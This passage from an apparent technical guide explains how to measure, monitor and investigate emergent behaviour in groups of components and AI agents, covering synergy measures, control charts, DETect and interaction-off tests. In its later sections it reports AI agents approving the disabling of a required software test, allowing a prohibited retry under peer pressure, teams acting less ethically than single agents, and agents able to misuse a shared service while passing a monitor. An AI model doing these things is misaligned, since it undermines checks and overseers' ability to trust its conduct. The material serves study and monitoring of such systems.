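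The score also depends on which parts are counted. Suppose a controller keeps the parity of the three lamps constant and stores that parity in memory. Ψ is 1 if the investigator counts only the lamps as parts, but 0 if the controller is also counted, because the controller alone carries the whole bit. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe emergence as relative to a particular division into parts.

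An engineer can conclude little from the score of a single recording. Comparing it with the score of the same system without interaction between its parts is much more useful, if someone can run or simulate that version.

### Ten copies of a model guess a number

Riedl (2025) applied these measures to AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see one another's guesses or know how many others were playing. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing from one side of the target to the other, so they had to behave differently from one another to succeed.

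Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and a suggestion to search by halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The "think about others" prompt added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. The group variable was the error in the total. For each agent, Riedl recorded how far its guess was from an equal share of the target, and reduced every value to high or low.

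He compared each group's Ψ with scores from shuffled copies of its own record. About 3.5% of the groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when he combined the evidence from all 600 groups, the *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results can be true if many groups score slightly higher than their shuffled copies and few score clearly higher. The pooled result is therefore evidence about such groups on average and helps little in judging any particular one. A small flaw in the shuffling could also produce an equally significant pooled result, because it would push all 600 scores the same way.

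A separate test looked for synergy in pairs of agents, meaning information about their next guesses that neither agent's current guess contains alone. About 32% of groups passed. As with the two untouched lamps, two unconnected agents can score above zero on this test. They would score 0.53 bits before any correction if each stayed on the high or the low side from one round to the next 90% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison, and different groups passed under different comparisons. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels and removed steady trends over time, groups with the plain and persona prompts passed and "think about others" groups did not. When he used a stricter baseline of simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, only the "think about others" groups passed.

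Riedl regards the stricter baseline as the better test and blames the earlier failure on sparse data. He has other evidence that the "think about others" prompt changed how the agents behaved. With it, the guesses of any three agents together carried much more information about the group's next error than they did with the other prompts, and the agents differed more consistently from one another. But the groups did not succeed significantly more often. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success by itself, although groups with both did better. Three other models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the swings.

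Riedl and Rosas present the findings again, but from the same experiment. The nearest thing to an outside check is *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), which compared other models with groups of people in the same game. It measured behaviour directly and did not calculate synergy. When the feedback included the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while the models overshot, correcting about 139%. In large groups, 19% of the human players kept one guess for an entire game, so the others had fewer changing guesses to adjust to. None of the models did this. Each agent's habits therefore offer a simple explanation for the swings in Riedl's groups, and any roles such agents develop are probably less fixed than people's.

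In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) controlled which agents could see which others' past moves. Ten copies of a small Qwen model played six games, including a version of the guessing game. In every game, an agent's next move depended on the earlier moves of the agents it could see, even after allowing for the trend in the whole group. In a game where each agent gains by contributing less to a common fund, groups did best when no agent could see another's past moves. Because the experimenters set the links, this is better evidence of influence between agents than a score calculated from a recording. However, agents without links still received a summary of the group's last result, so this was not a complete interaction-off test.

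### Errors from short records

Riedl's games end as soon as the group succeeds, so the records are short, and short records make unrelated things look related. If you toss two coins twice, both will change sides between the tosses one time in four, and each will then seem to predict the other perfectly. The estimated mutual information is 1 bit in those cases and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

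For longer records of unrelated variables, the average excess is roughly

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of values that the two variables can take and *N* is the number of observations. With two values each and 15 observations, the excess is about 0.05 bits. If one variable is the joint state of three agents, it has eight possible values and the excess is 0.34 bits. If each agent has three levels instead of two, there are 27 joint states, and at least 12 of them never occur in the record.

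The error can go in either direction. For ten agents, Ψ adds one estimate and subtracts ten, so ten agents guessing at random for 15 rounds would score about −0.43 without a correction. Estimates of synergy, by contrast, tend to be too high. An investigator who calculates both measures from one short record of agents with no synergy could find strong synergy by one measure and none by the other.

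Riedl reduced the problem by using few levels and adding half a count to every possible combination, so that none had a frequency of zero. The shuffled copies also help, because they are as short as the original and have roughly the same error. Each kind of shuffle tests for the structure it destroys. Swapping agents' guesses within a round removes any lasting roles but keeps the total. Rearranging the rounds in short blocks breaks up the longer sequence but keeps each round intact.

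A longer recording helps only if the system stays the same and each observation adds something new. Each fish recording contains 10,000 frames, taken at 20 per second. A fish changes little between frames, so they provide far less information than 10,000 independent observations would.

### States that no component reaches alone

The measures so far need a variable chosen in advance, and an investigator may not know which one to choose. Szabo and Teo, developing an idea of the computer scientist Aleš Kubík, compare sets of states instead. They describe each component by a grammar, a set of rules for writing symbols on a shared tape, so that every state of the system is a "word" on the tape. The emergent states are

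L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

*L*_whole is the set of states that the system reaches when its components interact. *L*_sum is the set of states found by running each component alone and combining the resulting states in every possible way. This is close to an interaction-off test applied to one state at a time. For the two robots in the corridor, *L*_ξ is empty if the words contain only positions. If the words also contain speed, *L*_ξ contains one state, in which both robots stand still in the middle.

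Szabo and Teo tested the method on simulated ducks and geese that followed Reynolds's three rules on an eight-by-eight grid. In one run with ten birds, the flock went through twelve different states before repeating, and all but the starting state were emergent. The method does not identify what the emergent states have in common, so Szabo and Teo supplied a definition of a flock: at least five birds of one kind flying together, each with a neighbour of its own kind. Ten of the eleven emergent states met this definition.

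The cost grows very quickly with the number of birds:

| Birds | States reached together | States combined from birds alone | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

Ten birds took about an hour. The table also shows that the share of states that are emergent rises from under half to 88%. In a crowded system, nearly every state depends on interaction somewhere, so a list of emergent states does little to help an engineer find the few that matter.

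To avoid calculating *L*_sum, Szabo and Teo estimate how much further each bird has moved from its starting state through interaction than it would have alone. They call a state emergent if the average exceeds a threshold. This shortcut let them analyse 1,024 birds on a much larger grid in about nine hours. With the threshold at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method labelled 4,060 of the 4,072 states emergent. The result depends largely on the threshold, since in a test with 64 birds and 220 states, 217 states would count as emergent at 0.2 but only three at 0.4.

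The shortcut covers only direct interaction, so researchers would need a different measure for agents that influence one another through a shared file, as those on OpenAI's improvised message board did.

Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, describe an even cheaper measure for systems whose components interact when they are close. For each state, they add up the distance from every component to its nearest neighbour and call the total *D*. The degree of interaction is then

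D′ = 1 − (D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

where *D*_min and *D*_max are the smallest and largest totals possible in that system. If four robots are each 2 metres from their nearest neighbour, *D* is 8. With a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 20, *D*′ is 0.75. The measure is quick to calculate, but it records only an opportunity to interact. A row of robots parked side by side with their power off would score close to 1. Szabo and colleagues also describe comparing a system's network of interactions with networks from systems that have already shown emergent behaviour. That could recognise a familiar pattern in a new place, but it is less suited to finding an unfamiliar one.

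### How a metric can create a jump

In machine learning, "emergent" often describes an ability that small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Wei and colleagues popularised this usage. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness can come from how researchers score the models, and Riedl and Rosas accept that such abilities can be artefacts of the metric.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right independently with the same probability, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. The expected score is then the probability for one step raised to the 20th power.

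| Accuracy on one step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a test gives credit only when every step is right, models whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 70% to 90% can seem to have learned little, and the next small improvements look like a breakthrough. A score that gave credit for each step would show no jump.

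The same thing can happen with a group of agents. If 20 agents work on separate machines and the test counts a success only when all of them finish, the group's score follows the same table even though the agents never interact. If a team's results jump after a model update, an engineer should therefore check how often each agent succeeds alone before attributing the jump to teamwork.

The argument shows only that a jump can be an artefact of the measure. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, adding one router changes the network itself, because the number of synchronised routers also jumps. An all-or-nothing score can also be right for a user who has no use for a program with 19 correct steps and one fatal mistake.

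Some jumps may also reflect a change inside a model. In *grokking*, a model suddenly becomes able to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that at this point the information inside the model shifts from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic, and they cite earlier measurements as partial support. They prefer synergy as a criterion because it does not depend on how a test is scored. They acknowledge, however, that the theory does not settle which units count as parts, what those parts should predict, how far ahead, or which formula defines shared information, and synergy depends on all four choices.

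## Monitoring a running system

The operator of a live system can rarely switch off the interaction to see what changes, and information measures may need more data than there is time to collect. A simpler approach is to monitor whether the system still behaves as it normally does. The monitor compares each new reading with a *baseline*, the record of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. It may detect a change without showing the cause.

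### What separate monitors miss

Suppose an operator keeps a separate log for each of 20 routers like those in Floyd and Jacobson's simulation. Each router sends a message about every two minutes both before and after the routers synchronise, so the individual logs barely change. A count of the messages sent across the whole network each second would show the change at once. Before synchronisation, most seconds contain no message and a few contain one or two. Afterwards, all 20 messages go out in the same second, followed by about two minutes with no messages.

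A group-level monitor can also detect a shift that is too small to notice in any one component. Suppose the response times of 100 servers each vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and all the servers become 5 milliseconds slower. On any one server, the change is half a standard deviation and looks like ordinary variation. But the average of 100 independent servers has a standard deviation of only 1 millisecond, so the same change is five standard deviations. The advantage shrinks if some of the ordinary variation has a common cause, such as the time of day, because averaging does not reduce variation that the servers share.

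AI agents that share a memory can shift together in this way, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a problem that no average would show, in which three agents separately plan the supplies, the attack and the intelligence gathering for one military operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the agents have assumed different positions and timetables for the same forces. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the assumptions in the three plans.

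*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a monitor that checks conditions the whole group should meet, such as a limit on how unequally the agents share a resource. The paper calls a persistent violation a harmful norm if no agent's own policy contains it. In simulations where some agents deliberately misbehaved, the monitor detected violations after a median of 71 steps, and a quarter of detections took more than 177 steps. Whether this is fast enough depends on the system. If a step lasts a second, 71 steps take just over a minute, but if it lasts a minute, the harm continues for more than an hour. As with model checking, designers also have to specify each condition beforehand.

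Organisations often divide monitoring between teams, which can hide patterns that span several parts of a system. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, give the example of a change in incoming data that makes a model less confident, which then alters an agent's decisions. Separate teams watching the data, the model and the decisions might each see a small change and ignore it. Xing and Lin recommend shared records that connect these layers, along with group-level measures of resource use, coordination quality and departures from the expected plan. Their chapter is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence of how well such records work.

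### DETect: each agent watches its surroundings

A central monitor may be unable to see every component, for example when thousands of cars belong to different people. *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) presents DETect, an algorithm that has the agents do the monitoring themselves. It relies on the effect that a group pattern has on the agents that form it. On an open road, drivers largely choose their own speed. In a jam, a car's speed depends closely on the speed of the cars around it, so each car can find signs of the jam in its own surroundings.

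For cars, the method works as follows:

1. Each car records its own speed and heading. It also records its neighbours' average speed and heading, how many there are, and the distance to the nearest.
2. It uses linear regression to test how strongly each of its own quantities is related to each of its neighbours'. The result is a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. A low value suggests a strong relation.
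3. It checks whether the *p*-values have changed, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). This adds up departures from the usual level, so a small change that persists eventually triggers a detection, while random ups and downs tend to cancel out.
4. It keeps a number between 0 and 1 for its belief that a group pattern has just formed or dissolved. At each step, it averages this belief with that of one randomly chosen neighbour, then mixes in its own latest test result, which is 1 for a change and 0 for no change.
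5. If the belief passes a threshold, the car reports an event.

Suppose a car's belief is 0.2, its neighbour's is 0.4, and the car's own test result has a weight of 5%. The average of the two beliefs is 0.3. The car's new belief is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335 if it has just detected a change, and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 if it has not. One car's mistake therefore has little effect, and beliefs become high only when many cars detect changes at around the same time.

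*Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (O'Toole, 2016), the thesis behind DETect, describes tests of the method in three simulations. Birds formed flocks, pedestrians walking in opposite directions sorted themselves into lanes, and cars caused congestion. DETect detected the pattern forming in all three simulations, but detected it disappearing only for the pedestrians and the cars.

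Chen, Du and Wang (2024), in *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection*, note that the original tests checked whether agents reported more events while a pattern was present than while it was absent. The tests did not measure how close the reports came to the moment of change. Chen and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct, *P*, with the share of real changes found, *R*:

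F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a run contains ten real changes and a detector raises 20 alarms. If five of those alarms each match a different change, *P* is 25%, *R* is 50% and the score is 0.33.

| Simulation | Agents | DETect | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | 150 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrians | 382 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Traffic on Manhattan's roads | 2,522 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

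DETect scored lowest on pedestrians, even though they were one of O'Toole's successes. The two results can both be right, because agents can report more events when lanes exist than when they don't, yet make those reports long after the lanes formed. A detector like this is more useful for judging a system's current state than for timing a change.

The comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who designed a rival method. They also set that method's alarm threshold using practice runs in which they knew when the changes happened. An operator facing a new kind of behaviour would have no such runs. Even with this advantage, their method did only slightly better than DETect in the traffic simulation, the most realistic of the three.

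Chen and colleagues achieved part of their improvement by recording where the reports came from. DETect only counts reports, but a hundred from neighbouring streets are much stronger evidence of a jam than a hundred scattered across a city. Dividing the area into regions and looking for patterns among them raised the average score by about 0.09.

O'Toole presents DETect as needing no central monitor, because the agents reach a shared conclusion by comparing beliefs. Chen and colleagues also dispute this. They argue that the agents must stay connected long enough to reach that conclusion, which moving cars rarely do, so something still has to collect and count the reports. Whether a central monitor is needed depends on who needs the alarm. A car can change its route based on its own belief, but a traffic authority that wants one alarm for the whole city has to gather reports from many cars.

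DETect can also miss emergent behaviour that leaves the relation between agents unchanged. For example, a monitor that compared only the ratio of the two booksellers' prices after each round would have detected no change in it as the prices climbed.

### Control charts for a group of AI agents

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) monitor AI agents that exchange text by asking every agent the same questions at regular intervals and tracking how the answers change, because these agents have no speed or heading to record. Their method adapts the *control chart*, a tool factories have long used to detect when a production process has changed.

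A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers. It then places each agent at each step as a point in a space, so that agents which answer alike are close together. Next, it compares the whole set of points at one step with the set at every other step, and summarises the group's state as a single position, *S*ₜ. The chart raises an alarm when

|Sₜ − μₜ| > kσₜ

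where *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions in the baseline, and *k* sets the sensitivity. If the baseline has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a chart with *k* = 3 raises an alarm below 0.25 or above 0.55.

Helm and colleagues tested this on five agents built on GPT-4o mini and 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten changed from time to time. Each agent began with the answers to a different set of ten questions and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never updated what they knew soon got only about 20% of the questions with changing answers right, which was no better than chance. Agents that kept learning did much better, so the group had to keep changing to stay useful.

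The group gradually moved outside the limits set from a *fixed baseline* (steps 100 to 300) and set off repeated alarms, although it was only learning. A *moving baseline*, recalculated from the latest 200 steps, followed the learning and avoided most of these false alarms. But a moving baseline can also adjust to a slow, harmful change and fail to flag it. Helm and colleagues found this weakness in simulations and proved it under stated assumptions. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off between accepting legitimate learning and detecting gradual harm.

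A moving baseline gradually absorbs even a sudden change, because new readings replace the old ones used to calculate it. The alarms then stop whether or not the group has recovered, so their stopping is not a reason to close an investigation.

An operator can reduce the problem by using separate baselines for questions with permanent answers and questions with changing ones. Once the agents have learned the 40 permanent answers, they have no good reason to change them, so a fixed baseline suits those questions. The other ten need a moving baseline, which is updated as the correct answers change. Separate baselines would not help with gradual harm that affects only the changing answers, so people would still have to check some of those against an outside source.

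Live monitoring would be harder than the experiment because Helm and colleagues calculated all the positions together after each run, so the position at step 400 depended partly on answers from later steps. A live monitor would have to fix its map of positions using data from an earlier period, and any misbehaviour during that period would distort the map. The chart also does not identify which agent caused a shift. It reflects only the agents' answers, so agents could misuse a shared service while answering all 50 questions normally.

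### How many false alarms to expect

The *false alarm rate* is the share of checks on a healthy system that raise an alarm. If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. A monitor that takes one reading a minute (1,440 a day), with limits set at *k* = 3 standard deviations, therefore raises about 4 false alarms a day. With *k* = 2, 4.55% fall outside the limits, so it raises about 65.

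A higher *k* reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes. The last column of the table gives the average time a fixed-baseline chart takes to detect a lasting shift of two standard deviations.

| *k* | False alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 65 a day | 2 minutes |
| 3 | About 4 a day | 6 minutes |
| 4 | One every 11 days | 44 minutes |
| 5 | One every 3.3 years | 12 hours |

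If faults are rare, four false alarms a day will outnumber the real ones. With one real fault a month, the person on call will see about 117 false alarms for each real one and may well start to ignore the alarms. Separate charts for 100 components would raise about 390 false alarms a day with *k* = 3, which is another reason to choose a few group-level quantities.

The false alarm rate changes if readings do not follow a normal distribution. Waiting times in a simple queue are roughly exponential, with many short waits and a few very long ones. In an exponential distribution, 1.8% of readings are more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the same chart would raise about 26 false alarms a day.

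Successive readings are also rarely independent, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not. A queue that is unusually long at 10:00 will probably still be long at 10:01, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Correlation also makes the baseline less certain. If the correlation between each reading and the next is 0.9 and fades steadily over time, the mean of 200 readings is about as uncertain as the mean of 11 independent ones. Instead of relying on the formula, operators can run the chart on several weeks of healthy operation and count the alarms.

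### Early warnings of a tipping point

A control chart flags readings that are far from normal. *Early-warning statistics* track how readings fluctuate, which may reveal a problem while the average still looks healthy. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a *tipping point*, where they can no longer return to their usual state. For example, a server that can handle 300 requests a second and has a backlog of 100 clears it in one second if 200 new requests arrive per second, but takes ten seconds if 290 arrive per second.

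The simplest model of this is a first-order process:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ

Here *x* is the system's distance from its usual state, *φ* is the share of that distance left after one step, and *ε* is a new random disturbance with variance *s*². Like the booksellers' multiplier, *φ* determines whether a disturbance shrinks or grows, with the boundary at 1. The new disturbance is unrelated to the old distance, so their variances add:

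Var(x) = φ²Var(x) + s²

Solving this gives

Var(x) = s² / (1 − φ²)

The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one reading and the next, equals *φ*. As *φ* approaches 1, both the variance and the autocorrelation rise.

| *φ* | Steps until a disturbance halves | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3*s*² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3*s*² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50*s*² |

A control chart with a moving baseline could hide this warning, because its limits widen as the standard deviation grows. To see it, an operator has to plot the variance and autocorrelation directly.

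These signs appear only if the system approaches the tipping point gradually. The database in the retry example could run steadily for months before a brief network failure overloaded it. The AWS outage also began suddenly, with a single deletion. The absence of these signs is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near. If users' demand becomes more erratic and *s*² doubles, the variance doubles too, although the system recovers as quickly as before. Checking the autocorrelation helps because it stays the same in this model, but short records give poor estimates of it. With 50 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.12, so an apparent rise to 0.6 could easily be estimation error.

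Chance alone can produce a convincing trend. If someone measures the variance of an unchanged system in four separate periods, the estimates will come out in rising order one time in 24. Among 50 healthy services, about two would show such a rise. A person who examines only the records of services that later failed could easily mistake a chance rise for a successful warning. A fair test also counts how often the same signs appear in services that did not fail.

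Rising variance and autocorrelation are therefore better reasons to check spare capacity than to shut a system down. Operators can measure recovery more directly by timing how long the queue takes to clear after each routine restart. If that time grows from ten seconds to a minute over several weeks while the load and backlog stay similar, the system has probably become more fragile.

### What should follow an alarm

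An alarm alone may not prevent harm, as OpenAI's early alert before the attack on Hugging Face showed. Somebody has to decide beforehand what response an alarm requires and who can pause the system.

A sensible first response to most alarms is to take another reading. Suppose a chart with *k* = 3 raises an alarm, and the operator confirms it only if a new, independent reading is more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side. This cuts false alarms from about four a day to one every 11 days, but it will also fail to confirm half of the alarms caused by real shifts of two standard deviations. Unconfirmed alarms should therefore stay on record, and the operator should not wait for a repeat reading before acting if the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse.

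Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how much AI agents' behaviour normally varies before deploying them. Testers run the same task repeatedly with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and record how much the agents' steps and final results differ. Without this, a team may react to meaningless differences. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

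If a change in the system's behaviour is larger than normal variation, investigators have to decide whether it is a justified response to new circumstances or unwanted drift. They need records of what the agents read, remembered and did, so operators should save the logs and memories before restarting anything.

A confirmed change may also mean that the system's approval no longer applies. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, point out that an agent which keeps memories can differ from the one that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. They argue that the decision to use such a system has to be a "continuing act", with conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They discuss several rules for renewing approval:

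| What has happened | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Behaviour has changed beyond what the approval covers | Renewed approval, even if nobody has announced an update |
| An agent has joined, or the group's structure has changed | A new assessment of the whole group, because testing the newcomer alone is not enough |
| Developers have announced an update | A check of which earlier test results still apply |
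| Developers have made a change within limits approved in advance | Continued use under the existing plan |

The first rule matters most for emergent behaviour, because interactions can change how a group behaves while every model and setting stays the same. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide how large a change should require renewed approval. If every alarm from a chart with *k* = 3 required it, the system would need renewed approval four times a day.

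Some of these rules come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where approved equipment usually changes less between inspections than a group of learning agents does. Richard and colleagues do not show that the rules would prevent failures in such groups.

Operators can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it a sample of the live system's inputs. Because both versions receive the same inputs, a difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from what the live system has accumulated than from a change in the outside world. This partly solves the problem of choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline. But legitimate learning also makes the two versions differ, so a person still has to judge the differences.

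Restoring the frozen copy would remove most of the drift, along with everything useful the agents had learned since approval. Operators could instead correct only the faulty memories, but these may already have spread into summaries and other agents' notes. Either way, they will need to record a new baseline afterwards, and the monitor will treat any remaining fault as normal.

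## Confirming the cause and changing the interaction

To find the cause of a change that a monitor has detected, an investigator has to run the system under different conditions and compare the results. A sensible order for a suspected case of emergent behaviour is:

1. Reproduce the behaviour from the logs.
2. Run the components without interaction.
3. Vary their number, their delays and how much they differ from one another.
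4. Give the whole job to a single component.
5. Locate the loop or link that produces the behaviour.
6. Change it.
7. Repeat the search for problems, in case the change has caused new ones.

The investigation may end early. If a component behaves just as badly by itself, the remedy lies in that component.

### Reproducing the behaviour and cutting the links

To reproduce a failure, an investigator restores the starting state and inputs from the logs and runs the system again. AI agents may act differently each time, so the investigator has to measure how often the failure recurs over repeated runs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reran, without changes, failed runs in which agents had ordered food or booked trips for a group of people. The second attempt succeeded in 45.5% of the failed runs with the model Opus 5 and 30.3% of those with Sonnet 5. An engineer who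 reruns one failed case after making a change could therefore easily credit the change with a success that was due to chance.

Cutting the links should stop the components from reacting to one another without depriving them of normal input. An agent that expects reports and receives none may fail for that reason alone. Recorded input is better, but it has to come from before the trouble began. If bordeebook's program received profnath's recorded prices from the weeks of the spiral, it would raise its own price each day, and the climb would appear to happen without any interaction.

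Components can also affect one another through shared resources. In one part of *Worse Together*, agents could not send messages but still drew on a single budget. A full interaction-off test gives each component its own copy of every shared file, queue and budget, and the size of the copy matters. Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts 100 jobs an hour. Giving each agent a private queue of 100 removes both the interaction and the shortage, while a private queue of 10 removes only the interaction. If the failures stop with 100 but continue with 10, the shortage caused them.

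### How many runs are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of runs when agents work in isolation and in 10% when they work as a group. The number of runs needed in each condition to detect the difference is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting one that does. With rates of 2% and 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135 runs in each condition.

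| Failure rate in isolation | Failure rate in the group | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |

In the middle row, the investigator should expect only about three failures in isolation and 13 or 14 in the group. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when counts are this small, and a more accurate one gives about 160. At four hours a run, as in Anthropic's test of agents with incompatible tasks, 270 runs would take 1,080 hours.

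The formula treats each run as one observation, even if ten agents in that run copy the same mistake from one another. The formula also assumes a single comparison. Someone who tests ten useless repairs at the 5% level has about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work.

If no failures occur in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and 135 clean runs with a rate of 2.2%. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that two models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, never allowed a prohibited fourth attempt when one teammate asked for it. When other teammates supported the request, the models allowed it in up to 8% and 6% of runs, respectively. If a test with a single requester had 30 runs, a clean record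 would not rule out a rate of 8% even without that support.

### Varying number, delay and diversity

Varying the size of a group can show whether an effect depends on how many others are involved or only on whether there are any. In another of that benchmark's tests, a teammate asked the model to approve disabling a required software test. The model approved about twice as often when other teammates supported the request, but adding more supporters made little difference, so having any support apparently mattered more than the number of supporters.

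The effect of group size is easy to confuse with the effects of other differences between groups. Paliskara and colleagues found that in groups of four Sonnet 5 agents sharing a computing budget, 66% of agents took at least one action, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. However, the larger groups also had different jobs and budgets. A cleaner test would change only the number of agents, keeping the jobs and the budget per agent the same.

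Delays are worth varying because a loop often depends on how old its information is. If a longer delay makes a swing slower or larger, that is evidence for a loop. For faults like the one in the AWS Enactors, a tester can make a rare order of events common by inserting a pause between a program's check and its write.

An investigator can vary diversity by mixing models, changing instructions or giving each agent a private random number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine jobs and two services, A with room for six and B with room for two. In all 24 runs where the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose A, so they completed six jobs per run when eight were possible. The researchers found that identical agents responding alike to identical information could be enough to cause the loss, which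 makes it correlated behaviour.

They also tested a rule that sent an agent to B if its private number was below 0.22. If nine agents follow this rule independently, they should complete about 7.4 jobs on average. Sometimes, by chance, too many agents will go to B or none will, but the agents do not have to communicate.

People can also provide the diversity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), mixed groups of people and agents had lower total travel costs than groups of only agents. But when a group included many agents, the agents did worse than the people. The experiment did not establish whether the wider spread of choices caused the improvement.

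### One agent for everyone, or one each

Unlike the interaction-off test, giving the whole job to a single component shows whether the job itself is too hard, because it keeps the task and the shortage but removes the division of work. *Worse Together* made this comparison in 77 scenarios across four settings, normally with 20 or more runs of each arrangement. In every scenario, several users wanted something from a resource that could not satisfy them all. Either one agent, the coordinator, served every user, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate.

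| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
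| Group meals and trips | Final order respects one user's special request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

The coordinator did better than the separate agents in all four settings, but the separate agents failed for different reasons. With the shared budget, many did nothing, and others used tokens on jobs that never finished. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When agents ordered meals and trips, they nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received the request when it placed the order.

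Removing the message channel lowered the score of Opus 5 teams from 30% to 7% with the shared budget, but raised success in the clinic from 69.5% to 81% in the runs available for comparison. The clinic agents could still read a shared calendar and patient notes. An engineer who knew only one of these results might have wrongly generalized about whether agents should message each other.

The repairs were just as specific to their settings. A *team lead*, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score with the shared budget in every version and at every team size. But the lead was instructed to spend the budget where it would do most good, while the coordinator had only been asked to do its best for everyone, so some of the gain may have come from clearer priorities.

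Results from the merge queue support this explanation. In its most crowded scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97%. Sonnet 5 reached only 67% with the order alone, and 95% when the agents were also told that the last change on the list had to stand down. The scores for these instructions come from four or five runs each, so small differences among them mean little.

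In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients the same day, together with advice on how to act on what the agents heard, raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are above the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not receive the new instructions, so the results show that the team could do the job but not that a team does it better than a coordinator.

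For meals and trips, letting only a lead confirm the order made almost no difference. In reruns of failed cases with Opus 5, 47% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. A check in the ordering platform that blocked orders while the agent had unread messages worked better. It raised the success rate to 73% with Opus 5, and from 30% to 62% with Sonnet 5. The check removed the delay between sending a request and reading it, which remained when only a lead could confirm the order.

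### Nobody responsible for the whole

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause and tested fixes, using five Claude models.

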